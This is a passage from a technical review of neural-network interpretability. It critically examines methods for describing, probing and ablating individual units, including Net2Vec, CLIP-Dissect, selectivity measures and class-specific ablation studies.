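The linear method came first with both priors, but with the fixed prior its lead over *CLIP-Dissect* was much smaller and not statistically significant in either network. The SigLIP prior may favour descriptions that came from SigLIP, but it may also remove more of the workers' errors, which pull all the correlations towards zero. In tests against known labels, the workers' ratings gave more accurate estimates with the SigLIP prior than without it. We can be fairly confident that the linear method is at least as good as the others, but less confident about the size of its lead.

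*Beyond Top Activations* attributes the result to the linear method being the only one designed to explain the entire range of activations. That claim is slightly too strong, since INVERT also uses the ranking of every image, though not the size of the activations. The explanation is plausible, but it also means that the method was fitted to something close to the measure used to evaluate it. A separate test, less closely tied to correlation, used the descriptions to find units in ResNet-50 that could recognise classes the network had not been trained on, such as types of scene. The linear method again did best on all three datasets, but on one of them it scored 0.727 to *CLIP-Dissect*'s 0.726.

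The language models' longer descriptions did not help on average. MAIA sometimes produced the best description of a unit, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but both language-model methods often produced descriptions that were too specific because they focused on the highest activations. The quality of their descriptions also varied more from unit to unit.

Some units scored well above the low averages. One unit in ViT-B-16 seemed to activate only on ibexes and other mountain goats, and several in that network had descriptions with correlations above 0.5. No unit in ResNet-50 scored very high. One of its units responded to both trains and invertebrates, so any single concept would describe it incompletely. A low score can therefore mean that the method missed a good description, or that no short description of the unit exists.

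### Describing what a unit does to the output

All these methods describe which inputs activate a unit, but an accurate description of those inputs can still leave out how the unit affects the network's output. In a language model, for example, a unit might be active after mentions of a telephone and make words such as "called" more likely. "Telephones" would be a good description of its inputs, but someone who wanted to change the model's behaviour would also need to know the unit's effect on words such as "called".

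Researchers can test whether an input-based description captures this effect by replacing the network's real activations with the simulated ones and checking whether the output stays the same. Oikarinen and Weng's linear descriptions scored only 0.073 out of 1 on such a test, even though they had the highest correlations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* also tested whether units in GPT-2 XL had a causal role in how the model used the concepts in their descriptions, and found little or no evidence that they did. The descriptions may have been wrong, or other units may carry the same concepts and single units may have little influence.

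Other researchers base the description on the unit's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two methods to do this for language models. One increases a component's activation and records which tokens become more likely. The other multiplies the component's output weights by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final list of numbers into token scores, which directly shows the tokens the component promotes. These descriptions predicted a component's effect on the output better than descriptions of its inputs did, and combining the two kinds worked best overall.

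Output-based descriptions avoid some of the problems with top examples because they don't depend on which inputs a dataset contains. But the direct calculation includes only a unit's direct path to the output. A unit in an early layer may work mainly by changing what later layers do, so the tokens it promotes directly may have little to do with its function. Increasing the activation and measuring the change in output captures these indirect effects, although a large increase can push the model into a state that ordinary text never produces.

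## Is one unit enough for a concept, and does it serve only that concept?

A unit can be hard to describe because it responds to several concepts, and a concept can be hard to find in any one unit because several units share it. Fong and Vedaldi measured these two problems separately. A filter encodes a concept fully if the network needs no other filter for it, and exclusively if the filter encodes nothing else. Their framework, Net2Vec, compares the best single filter for each concept with a weighted combination of all the filters in the layer.

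### A weight for every filter

Fong and Vedaldi studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They used labelled pictures from Broden, the Network Dissection dataset. They set two tasks, classification (deciding whether a picture contains a concept) and segmentation (marking where it appears). They tested 1,189 concepts in classification but 682 in segmentation, because Broden labels scenes and textures only for whole pictures.

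For classification, they averaged each filter's activation map into one number $\bar a_k(x)$ and learned a weight $w_k$ for every filter, plus an offset $b$:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k\,\bar a_k(x)\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a concept from a layer's activations. The function $\sigma$ turns the probe's output into a probability. Half of the test pictures contained the concept, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The single-filter version was retrained using only the filter whose weight was largest in absolute value.

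Segmentation works position by position and uses the threshold $T_k$ from Network Dissection, which only 0.5% of a filter's activations exceed:

$$M(x;w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big).$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the filter's activation exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise. A position is in the mask if $M$ is above one half, which happens when the weights of the filters above their thresholds sum to more than zero. The single filter in this task was the one with the highest IoU on the training pictures. All reported scores come from separate validation pictures.

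A combination of filters can outperform a single filter in two ways. If one filter responds to both dogs and cats and another only to cats, subtracting the second response from the first leaves a response to dogs. If a layer has a separate filter for each kind of lamp, as in the earlier example, adding their responses gives a response to lamps in general. A filter takes part in several concepts only in the first case. So when a combination does better, that is evidence that the concept needs several units, but it doesn't by itself show a distributed code.

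### How often the combination wins, and by how much

The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the single filter.

| AlexNet layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

These percentages are less decisive than they sound, because any individual filter is a special case of the combination, with all the other weights at zero. A well-fitted combination therefore can't do worse than a single filter on its training pictures, and it does worse on new ones only if it has overfitted or the training went badly. Even if the extra filters helped only slightly, we should expect the combination to do at least as well for most concepts.

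Of the 133 classification failures that Fong and Vedaldi examined in the fifth layer, 103 involved concepts shown in at most 20 training pictures, and all but one involved concepts shown in fewer than 100. In segmentation, the failures were mostly concepts with between 10 and 100 training pictures, or objects that covered less than 1% of a picture on average. AlexNet's fifth layer has only 169 positions per picture, so an object that small fills fewer than two of them. These failures are therefore poor evidence that a single filter encodes the concept fully. Fong and Vedaldi mention a failure rate of "around 10%", but almost a quarter of concepts failed in segmentation at the fifth layer.

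The size of the gain is more informative. Combinations improved on single filters by a factor of two to four in networks trained with labels, including AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, and by a factor of five to six in five versions of AlexNet trained without labels, for example by tracking objects in video or predicting sounds. These factors presumably refer to segmentation, because an accuracy that starts at 50% can't increase fivefold.

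Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the self-supervised networks encode Broden's concepts in a more distributed way. They may be right, but a ratio can also be large because the single filter scores very low. A rise in IoU from 0.01 to 0.055 is a factor of 5.5, while a rise from 0.05 to 0.15 is a factor of 3, though the second gain is more than twice as large. A network trained without object labels may instead have fewer filters that match Broden's words.

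More recent networks show a similar gap. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) used three convolutional networks and three transformers to segment people, vehicles and animals in photographs from MS COCO, a collection in which objects are outlined. These are the average IoU scores in the last layer they examined in each network.

| Network | Best single filter | 16 filters | All filters |
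|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (convolutional) | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| MobileNetV3 (convolutional) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| DETR (transformer) | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| ViT (transformer) | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| SWIN (transformer) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

Using all the filters more than doubled the score in every network. A difference of about 0.3 in IoU is too large to attribute to a few weights that happened to fit well. Still, the method used to turn activations into a mask put the single filter at a disadvantage in both segmentation studies.

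### The threshold affects the comparison

Fong and Vedaldi criticise looking only at extreme responses, yet their own segmentation test discards all but the top 0.5%. The test combines filters using learned weights, but its only input from each filter is whether the response falls in that top 0.5%.

Suppose ten filters each respond to every dog pixel and to nothing else, in a dataset where dogs cover 5% of all positions. The test keeps only the strongest tenth of each filter's responses, so a single filter scores at most 0.1, even though it would detect every dog pixel with a lower threshold. If the ten filters respond most strongly to different parts of the dogs, their combination could score 1. The test would then show a tenfold gain from combining filters, although one filter already encodes the concept perfectly.

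The limit applies only to concepts that cover more than 0.5% of positions, and many in Broden are rarer. For more common concepts, the gain reflects both the information the other filters add about the concept and the extra area they let the mask cover. A single filter's mask covers 0.5% of positions, but if the 256 filters were independent, at least one would be above its threshold at about 72% of positions.

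Mikriukov and colleagues avoided this problem but may have introduced the opposite one. They included a position in the mask whenever the weighted sum was above zero, and applied the same rule to single filters. If a filter had a small positive activation almost everywhere, its mask would cover almost the whole picture, and its IoU would be about the share of the picture that the object fills. Some of the scores near 0.2 may reflect little more than the object's size. Adjusting the threshold for each filter would have made the comparison fairer.

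The classification test is fairer in this respect because it uses the filters' average activations without a cutoff at 0.5% and gives the single filter its own trained weight and offset. The combination of filters still did at least as well as the single filter for 88.1% of concepts in the fifth layer. This is better evidence on whether one filter is enough than the 75.7% from segmentation, even though averaging over the whole picture can hide a strong response to a small object.

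Another limitation of segmentation is that Fong and Vedaldi trained and scored each combination of units only on pictures that contain the concept. A "dog" mask that also covered every cat would lose points only on pictures containing both animals. The combination may have learned to separate dogs from grass and furniture but not from other animals.

### How many filters a concept needs

Fong and Vedaldi tested how many filters a concept needs by keeping only those with the largest weights, retraining on those alone, and increasing their number until the average score stopped improving. In the fifth layer of AlexNet, segmentation was best with 8 filters for materials and parts of objects, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In classification, scores for most types of concept levelled off by about 50 filters, though scenes were close to their best with 15 and materials needed more.

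They took this method of choosing filters from Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, who had shown in 2014 that most object classes in PASCAL, another set of labelled photographs, can't be classified well with only a few units.

These numbers don't tell us how many filters encode each concept, because the largest weights don't always belong to the most useful filters. If two nearly identical filters both detect dogs well, training may give each a weight of 0.5, and a less useful filter with a weight of 0.6 would then rank first. A better choice of filters might reach the same score with fewer. The single-filter classification results have the same problem, since the filter with the largest weight may not have been the best one.

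The segmentation scores for materials and parts peaked at 8 filters, then fell. Extra filters can't remove information, so the fall must come from the training, which Fong and Vedaldi say became less stable with more weights to learn. The peak at 8 therefore partly reflects the limits of the training.

For colours, the threshold probably explains much of the high number. An average colour covers about 9% of positions, so covering it would take at least 18 masks of 0.5% each, even with no overlap. The deeper layers may also keep little information about colour, which was the only type of concept that didn't follow the general improvement with depth.

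The MS COCO results seem to contradict the figure of 16 for objects. In all six networks, 16 filters fell well short of the full combination, achieving 25% to 43% of the total gain in the convolutional networks and 3% to 16% in the transformers. The number of filters in the layer doesn't fully explain this, because DETR's layer has 256 channels, the same as AlexNet's fifth layer.

However, Mikriukov and colleagues made their 16-filter version by setting all the other weights in the full combination to zero, apparently without retraining the remaining 16. Those 16 weights may work badly without the others. For example, if the full combination uses 16 filters to find animals and 30 others to subtract whatever else those 16 respond to, removing the 30 leaves a poor detector. Retraining the 16 weights could recover some of the loss. The results are therefore good evidence that the full combination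 spreads its weight over many filters, but weaker evidence that no set of 16 would be enough.

### Filters that serve many concepts

Fong and Vedaldi tested whether each filter serves only one concept by counting the concepts for which it was the best filter. In the first layer, about 15% of filters were best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and a similar share were best for at least 30 in classification. Each of the other layers also had several filters that met these thresholds. Many filters were not the best for any concept.

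Some sharing is unavoidable here. The first layer of their AlexNet has 64 filters, so each is the best choice for 18.6 of the 1,189 concepts on average. Every concept gets a best filter, even if no filter carries much information about it. But the concepts are spread more unevenly than they would be by chance. Random assignment would give fewer than 1% of the filters 30 or more concepts. The popular filters are therefore useful for many concepts, or at least less bad than the alternatives.

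A filter shared by several concepts may also have a single meaning that the dataset splits across several labels. Filter 66 in the fifth layer helps to identify sheep, horses and cows, and its best examples show the torsos of farm animals. If Broden had a label for "farm animal torso", this filter might appear to serve only that concept. A researcher needs some evidence that the concepts are unrelated before calling a unit polysemantic.

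A better test of exclusivity counts how often a filter responds to the wrong thing. Gale and colleagues compared several measures of this in AlexNet and found that they disagreed badly. One popular measure, class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS), compares the unit's mean activation $\mu_A$ for a class with its mean $\mu_{\neg A}$ for everything else:

$$\mathrm{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}.$$

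Of the 2,239 units tested in the seventh layer, 1,487 had a CCMAS above 0.9 out of 1. But a unit can score that high while missing most of the pictures in its class. Suppose there are 1,000 classes of equal size, and a unit's activation is 10 for a tenth of the pictures in one class and for 0.5% of all other pictures, and zero otherwise. Its mean activation is 1 for that class and 0.05 for the other pictures, so its CCMAS is 0.905. Yet the unit misses 90% of its class, and 98% of the pictures that activate it belong to other classes.

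The choice of measure can also make a unit look better or worse than it is. Unit 3290 had the highest informedness, 0.91 for Monarch butterflies, compared with 0.82 for unit 1199. That score means 95.5% accuracy in a test with equal numbers of Monarchs and other pictures, as in Net2Vec's classification task. But Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the pictures above the unit's best threshold were not Monarchs. That figure is slightly too high, since their picture counts allow at most about 98%, but Monarchs are rare enough that false alarms far outnumber hits, as they did for unit 1199.

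This difference helps explain why a network would use several units. Suppose a unit responds to 97% of Monarchs and 6% of other pictures. For each Monarch in the dataset, it would also respond to about 35 other pictures. If three such units made independent errors, all three would respond to 91% of Monarchs but only 0.02% of other pictures, or about one other picture for every seven Monarchs. Real units make correlated errors, so the improvement would be smaller, but units that are poor detectors on their own can still be accurate together.

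Gale and colleagues also examined the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks. On average, pictures of buses activated these units more than other pictures did, but buses made up less than 75% of the 60 pictures that activated each unit most. This test is harsh on a unit that detects buses wherever they appear, because ImageNet gives each picture only one class, so a street scene with a bus in the background would count as a false alarm.

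In another experiment, people viewed images synthesised to activate each unit and said whether the images had an object in common. At least 80% of viewers saw a common object for 59% of AlexNet's output units, but for only 4% of units in the fifth layer and 3% in the sixth. Even these few fifth- and sixth-layer units did not reliably respond to the object that viewers named. For those in the fifth layer, the viewers' answer matched the class of the photograph that activated the unit most only about a third of the time.

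Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers, though they accept that how selective a unit must be to count as one is "a terminological point". A reasonable standard, which they mention, is that some threshold should give more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. None of the units they describe in detail meets it. Their evidence is strong against units that detect every member of an ImageNet class and nothing else, but these classes are very specific, and a unit could still be an excellent detector for fur or wings.

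### When a network might need dedicated units

The small recurrent networks mentioned earlier, which had units for single letters, suggest one reason a network might develop a local code. Gale and colleagues cite experiments by Bowers and colleagues in which such units appeared when a network learned to recall a series of words, but not when it learned words one at a time.

Overlapping patterns can become ambiguous when a network holds several items in memory at once. Suppose a network represents "cat" by activating units 1 and 2, "dog" by 3 and 4, "cow" by 1 and 3, and "pig" by 2 and 4. A cat and a dog together activate all four units, but so do a cow and a pig. With one unit per animal, the two pairs would be easy to tell apart.

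AlexNet may have less need for dedicated units because it gives only one label per picture. This explanation fits the results, but the recurrent networks were also much smaller, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.

### Concept vectors

Fong and Vedaldi learn one weight per filter for each concept and treat these weights as a vector that represents the concept. They compare two concepts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

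In the segmentation task, the vector closest to "dog" was "cat" (0.81), followed by "horse" and "muzzle" (both 0.73). In classification, the closest were "muzzle" (0.73), "paw" (0.65) and "tail" (0.52). The two tasks probably differ because a picture of a dog usually also contains a muzzle and paws, so classifying whole pictures rarely requires telling them apart. "Bedroom" was very close to "headboard" (0.90) for the same reason. A concept vector therefore reflects what helped with a particular task and can include things that appear alongside the concept.

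Fong and Vedaldi also add and subtract vectors. Starting with "grass", subtracting "green" and adding "blue" gives a vector whose nearest concept is "sky". That result is striking, but the similarity is only 0.17, and the closest of 682 random vectors in 256 dimensions would typically have a similarity of nearly 0.2. One chosen example with such a low similarity is weak evidence for a general rule. In contrast, the similarity of 0.81 between "dog" and "cat" is far higher than chance would produce.

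For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi also compared every filter's own IoU with its weight in the concept vector, counting negative weights as zero. The correlation was statistically significant for 47% of concepts in the first layer and 82% in the fifth. Filters that detect a concept well on their own thus tend to have large weights. The combination of filters therefore looks more like a pool of partial detectors than a code that can't be read one unit at a time.

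A statistically significant correlation can still be weak. With 256 filters, a correlation of about 0.16 passes the test, but a filter's own score would then account for less than 3% of the variation in the weights. The first layer has fewer filters, so it needs a correlation of about 0.32, which may explain part of the difference between layers. Setting negative weights to zero also leaves out filters that help by providing evidence against a concept.

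Even a single vector may be too simple to represent a concept. Mikriukov and colleagues learned a separate vector for every picture and looked for clusters among the vectors. In the two object detectors, YOLOv5 and DETR, the vectors for "car" formed groups for close, middle-distance and distant cars. In the four classifiers, they formed only the close and middle-distance groups, perhaps because ImageNet mostly has pictures of large, central objects. The vectors for cars, buses and trucks also overlapped, partly because the labels were inconsistent and partly because people call a wide range of vehicles trucks.

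To test whether these clusters matter, they averaged the vectors in each one and used the best-matching average for each picture. This scored between 0.03 and 0.08 higher than using one vector per concept in the middle layers of five networks, but lower in the last layers of all three transformers. Choosing the best match for each picture also gives the clusters an advantage, so the evidence that a concept needs several directions is only modest.

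### Directions found without labels

Researchers can also look for important directions without choosing concepts first. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) borrowed the idea of a tuning dimension from neuroscience. A tuning dimension is a property of the input, such as the angle of a line, that explains much of the variation in a group of neurons' responses. Many units may each prefer a different angle, so the group represents angle even though no single unit does.

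They compared several standard methods for finding such directions. Principal component analysis picks the directions along which activations vary most, with each at right angles to the others. Independent component analysis looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, and these need not be at right angles. On an artificial set of 28 filters that differed in the width, angle and phase of the stripes they preferred, independent components recovered all three properties, while principal components missed the angle.

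In the first layer of GoogLeNet, independent components matched all seven properties that Dey and colleagues expected to find, and principal components matched five. In the second layer, independent components matched seven and principal components matched six. The expected properties came from an earlier study that had already found them by examining individual units. Dey and colleagues also judged the matches by eye, and they warn about confirmation bias. The results show that directions across a group of units can capture a graded property that no single unit covers, at least for simple patterns. But not every mathematically convenient set of directions will be easy to interpret, and the study provides little evidence about objects in deeper layers.

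### Searching for a few good units

Keeping the filters with the largest weights is a shortcut. A sparse probe looks directly for a small set of units that predicts the concept well:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \mathrm{Loss}(w,b) \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ non-zero weights}.$$

With $k = 1$, the probe finds the best single unit. If its accuracy is high and barely rises with larger $k$, one unit is enough to predict the concept. Finding the exact best set can take a lot of computation, since there are about 410 trillion ways to choose 8 units from 256. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues developed the approach for language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023).

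A sparse probe tests whether a few units are enough to predict a concept, but not whether they respond only to that concept. The best unit for predicting "dog" may respond just as strongly to cats if the test includes few cats. Knauer and Rodner encountered this limit in TabPFN, the tabular-data network in which they found no grandmother cells. When they searched every pairing of a unit with a diagnostic code, they found pairs that scored higher on both association strength and selectivity than those from sparse probes.

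They based both measures on a unit's rank. For each unit and code, they calculated the share of units associated with the code at least as strongly as that unit, and took the negative logarithm, which they call surprisal. A unit's selectivity for a code is its surprisal for that code divided by the sum of its surprisals for all codes. For each code, the most strongly associated of the 2,304 units gets the maximum surprisal of 7.74, even if its association is weak. A unit with a selectivity of 0.73 for a code may therefore stand out from other units without detecting that code well.

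That score belonged to a unit associated with congenital conditions, in a network that predicted transfers to intensive care. It was statistically significant, as was another unit's score of 0.62 for transport accidents in a different task. The best units in the other two tasks scored 0.53 and 0.30, and neither score was significant.

A follow-up, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), used the strength of the association instead of the rank and tested a newer version of TabPFN. It shuffled the patients' diagnoses and repeated the calculation to estimate what would occur by chance. Fewer than 1% of the network's units were both significantly associated with a particular code and selective for it. Sparse probes again missed the most selective pairs.

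Some of these few units had a plausible role. One in the first layer was associated with a group of disorders of body fluids and salts, and noticeably less with dehydration, even though the network's input combines both in one item. Another, near the end of the network, was associated with circulatory diseases in general. A unit can therefore come to follow a fairly specific concept even if the network isn't trained on that concept's label.

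The 1% figure depends on the test. Knauer and colleagues had to correct for a very large number of unit and code pairs, and one task had only 352 training samples, so the test could easily miss moderate associations. Selectivity also depends on the number of codes. A unit equally associated with all 24 broad categories would have a selectivity of 4%, but one equally associated with 354 specific diagnoses would have only 0.3%, so these scores are not directly comparable. It would also be a mistake to apply the result to language models, which learn from very different data.

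### Information that the network may not use

Every result based on a learned combination has the same limitation, because a probe can find information in a layer that the network ignores. Suppose two units have these activations, where $d$ measures how much dog a picture contains and $g$ how much grass, each between 0 and 1:

$$u_1 = 2 + d + g, \qquad u_2 = 2 + d - g.$$

If the next layer only adds the two units, it receives $4 + 2d$, and grass has no effect on the output. A probe can still recover grass perfectly by calculating $(u_1 - u_2)/2$. The two units together therefore contain information about grass, but the network doesn't use it.

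A probe on all the units is also unaffected by the choice of axes, because its weights can absorb any rotation, as the weights of BERT's next step can. The full combination would therefore classify just as accurately if a random rotation replaced the network's units with mixtures of those units. Only the scores for one or a few units depend on the choice of axes. To test how much better those units are than arbitrary directions, a researcher could compare the best 8 units with the best 8 of 256 random directions, much as Bau and colleagues did for single directions. If the random directions did equally well, the need for many units would not be particular evidence of how the network organises its concepts.

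Probes can also miss information. Fong and Vedaldi note that their probe uses only linear combinations of units, so a concept that depends on two units being active together, but on neither alone, could get a low score even if later layers use it. To learn which units the network relies on for a concept, researchers have to change the units' activations and see how the output changes.

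## What happens to a network when single units are removed or changed?

Changing a unit's activation while keeping the input the same tests whether the unit affects the output, which a probe or a correlation can't show. A unit may track a concept closely and have no effect on the output, or it may have a large effect without tracking anything a person can name.

### Choosing a replacement value

Zero ablation sets a unit's output to zero, which is a reasonable neutral value for a unit that is silent on most inputs. A unit that outputs 5 on every input carries no information, but setting it to zero removes a constant that later layers always received, which could ruin the output. Mean ablation sets a unit to its average output, so it would leave this unit unchanged. However, the average isn't always neutral either. If a unit outputs 10 on one input in twenty and 0 on the rest, mean ablation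 sets it to 0.5, a value it never produces.

The earlier example with dogs and grass shows a further problem. The next layer received $u_1 + u_2 = 4 + 2d$, which lies between 4 and 6. Setting $u_1$ to zero leaves $2 + d - g$, which is never above 3, so the next layer gets values it never received in training. If $d$ and $g$ average 0.5, mean ablation gives $5 + d - g$, which is back between 4 and 6. But with either method, $u_1$ no longer cancels the $-g$ in $u_2$, so grass affects the output, which it didn't do in the intact network. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the network used $u_1$ to respond to grass.

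Mean ablation can do more damage than zero ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed growing numbers of units from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Using the mean did significantly more damage than using zero. In language models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the two methods on groups of MLP units, scoring how necessary each group was. For units chosen by one technique, the score averaged 0.49 with both methods. For units chosen by another, it averaged 0.50 with zero and 0.45 with the mean. In two Llama models, the second technique's scores fell from 0.49 and 0.48 with zero to 0.36 and 0.39 with the mean. The choice of method changed the size of some effects by about a quarter but did not overturn the main findings.

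### Selective units and overall performance

If single units matter because they detect particular things, removing the most selective ones should harm the network most. Morcos and colleagues tested this in a small network for handwritten digits, the CIFAR-10 networks and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They measured selectivity with the same formula as CCMAS, based on the class that activated each unit most on average. They set each unit's activation to zero and recorded how much the loss on test images rose.

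A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage its removal did. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Pooling the layers could explain part of this negative correlation, since selectivity rises with depth while ablation does most damage in early layers. When Morcos and colleagues examined each layer separately, the negative relationship came mainly from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

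Morcos and colleagues found that networks that depended heavily on single units did worse on new images. They trained some networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and these lost accuracy faster as units were removed. Among 200 networks trained on the same correct labels, the five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation lowered selectivity and made networks more robust. They concluded that studying highly selective units, or the inputs that activate a unit most, might be misleading.

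A unit can score high on this formula while missing most of its class, but this can't fully explain the results, which were similar with mutual information, a measure that also credits units for carrying information about several classes. A more serious limit is that both measures concern the network's output classes. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested units selective for features, such as wheels or fur.

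### Damage to particular classes

Measuring only overall performance can also miss what a unit does. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment but recorded the change in accuracy for every class. They removed a unit whose top images showed beds from an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the "waterfall" class by 50 points.

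These figures are compatible because each class contributes little to the average. A fall of 50 points in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by 0.14 points. Removing any single unit in the three plotted layers changed overall accuracy by less than one point. But for more than half of the units in the fifth convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

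The worst-affected of 365 classes will always show some damage, so this result needs a control. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random, set the activations along one new axis to zero and undid the rotation. Removing a random direction in this way did less damage to its worst-affected class than removing a unit did, so the concentration of damage is a property of the units and not of every direction in the layer.

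Removing highly selective units still caused less overall damage, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it caused more damage to the worst-affected class, so selectivity looked more useful by this measure. Zhou and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which class a unit's removal would harm most, using the unit's IoU scores for labelled concepts. On networks it had not been trained on, the classifier was right 38.7% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. A unit's concept label therefore gives a clue to its role, though most of these predictions were wrong.

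The effect of removing a unit also depends on how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues used dropout, switching off a random half of the fifth layer's units at each training step. Removing any one unit then did much less damage to the class its removal affected most. The layer also had far fewer units with readable labels, and the network's accuracy was 2% lower. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that, within a network, some units were important for most classes, some for particular classes and others for none.

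### Redundancy and groups of units

Single-unit ablation can miss a unit's role if other units do the same job. Suppose two units each output 2 for dogs, and the next layer reports a dog whenever their sum exceeds 1. Removing either unit changes nothing, but removing both stops the network from detecting dogs. If removing a unit has no effect, that shows only that the network doesn't need it while all the other units remain.

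Zhou and colleagues removed units one by one, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by an average of about 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten, while removing randomly chosen units had a negligible effect.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) also tested keeping a few units and removing the rest. They used the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another classifier trained on the 365 scenes. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy on training images, then measured the effect of removing groups of units on separate images. They measured accuracy for each class with a balanced test of that class against all others, so guessing would score 50%.

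| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units for the class "ski resort" had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees, so the class depends on several units that each match a different part of the scene. Other classes were similar. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, whereas removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

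The twenty units also help the network recognise scenes other than ski resorts. The balanced score is the average of the share of ski resorts recognised and the share of other scenes correctly rejected. If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, it recognises about 63% of ski resorts when intact and about 7% after losing the twenty units, a loss of 56 points. The 0.7-point fall in the overall average adds up to about 255 points across all classes, so most of the loss was in other classes. Bau and colleagues also found that the units with the clearest labels tended to be important to many classes.

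The last row is weaker evidence that twenty units are enough. A network that classifies only 2.1% of pictures correctly may label many of them "ski resort". If it gave that label to 80% of ski resorts and a quarter of all other scenes, it would score 77.5% on the balanced test, but fewer than 1% of the pictures it labelled "ski resort" in the full collection would show one. Removing 492 units also gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

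### Removing trees and adding doors

Interventions are easier to interpret in a network that generates images, because researchers can look for the concept in the output. Bau and colleagues used a generator that turns random numbers into pictures of churches. They ranked the units in one layer by their IoU with trees in the finished picture, then set the top 20 to zero. Over 10,000 pictures, the tree area fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed the same, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them.

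The loss of tree area when these units were removed is better evidence that they help produce trees than a high IoU alone. The units identified from their top responses had the expected effect, but almost half of the tree area remained, so other units must contribute too.

Bau and colleagues also chose positions in an image and raised 20 door units there to the threshold for their top 1% of activations. This easily added doors to buildings, especially where there was already a window, and the new doors matched the building's size and style. The same activations almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree. Whether these units produce a door therefore depends on what other units are doing.

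### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation tests a network that has already learned to use the unit. To find out whether a network needs selective units in the first place, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training. Training normally reduces a classification loss, and they added a term for the average selectivity index $\mu_{SI}$ of the units:

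$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting and did not apply this term to the output layer, because that layer has to be selective for classes.

In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, penalizing selectivity with $\alpha = -1$ lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. With selectivity at 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network, and it fell only when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting, and at $\alpha = 5$ the ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

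The penalty might have only moved selectivity from single units to combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective weighted combinations of units, which also became less selective as the penalty grew. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the best combinations stayed about as selective as before. In these layers near the output, class information may have moved from individual units to combinations of them rather than disappearing.

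The experiment is strong evidence that image classifiers don't need units that prefer one class, but it doesn't show that they can do without units for concepts. Suppose half the classes are furry animals, and a unit responds equally to all of them and to nothing else. Its selectivity index is about $(1 - 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 0.33$, slightly below the average in an ordinary ResNet18, even though it detects furry animals perfectly. A penalty on class selectivity could even favour such a unit over one that detects a single breed.

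Selectivity may also matter more early in training than later. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) concludes that selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the data. A trained network might therefore keep selective units that were useful early on but are no longer necessary.

### Testing what a description implies

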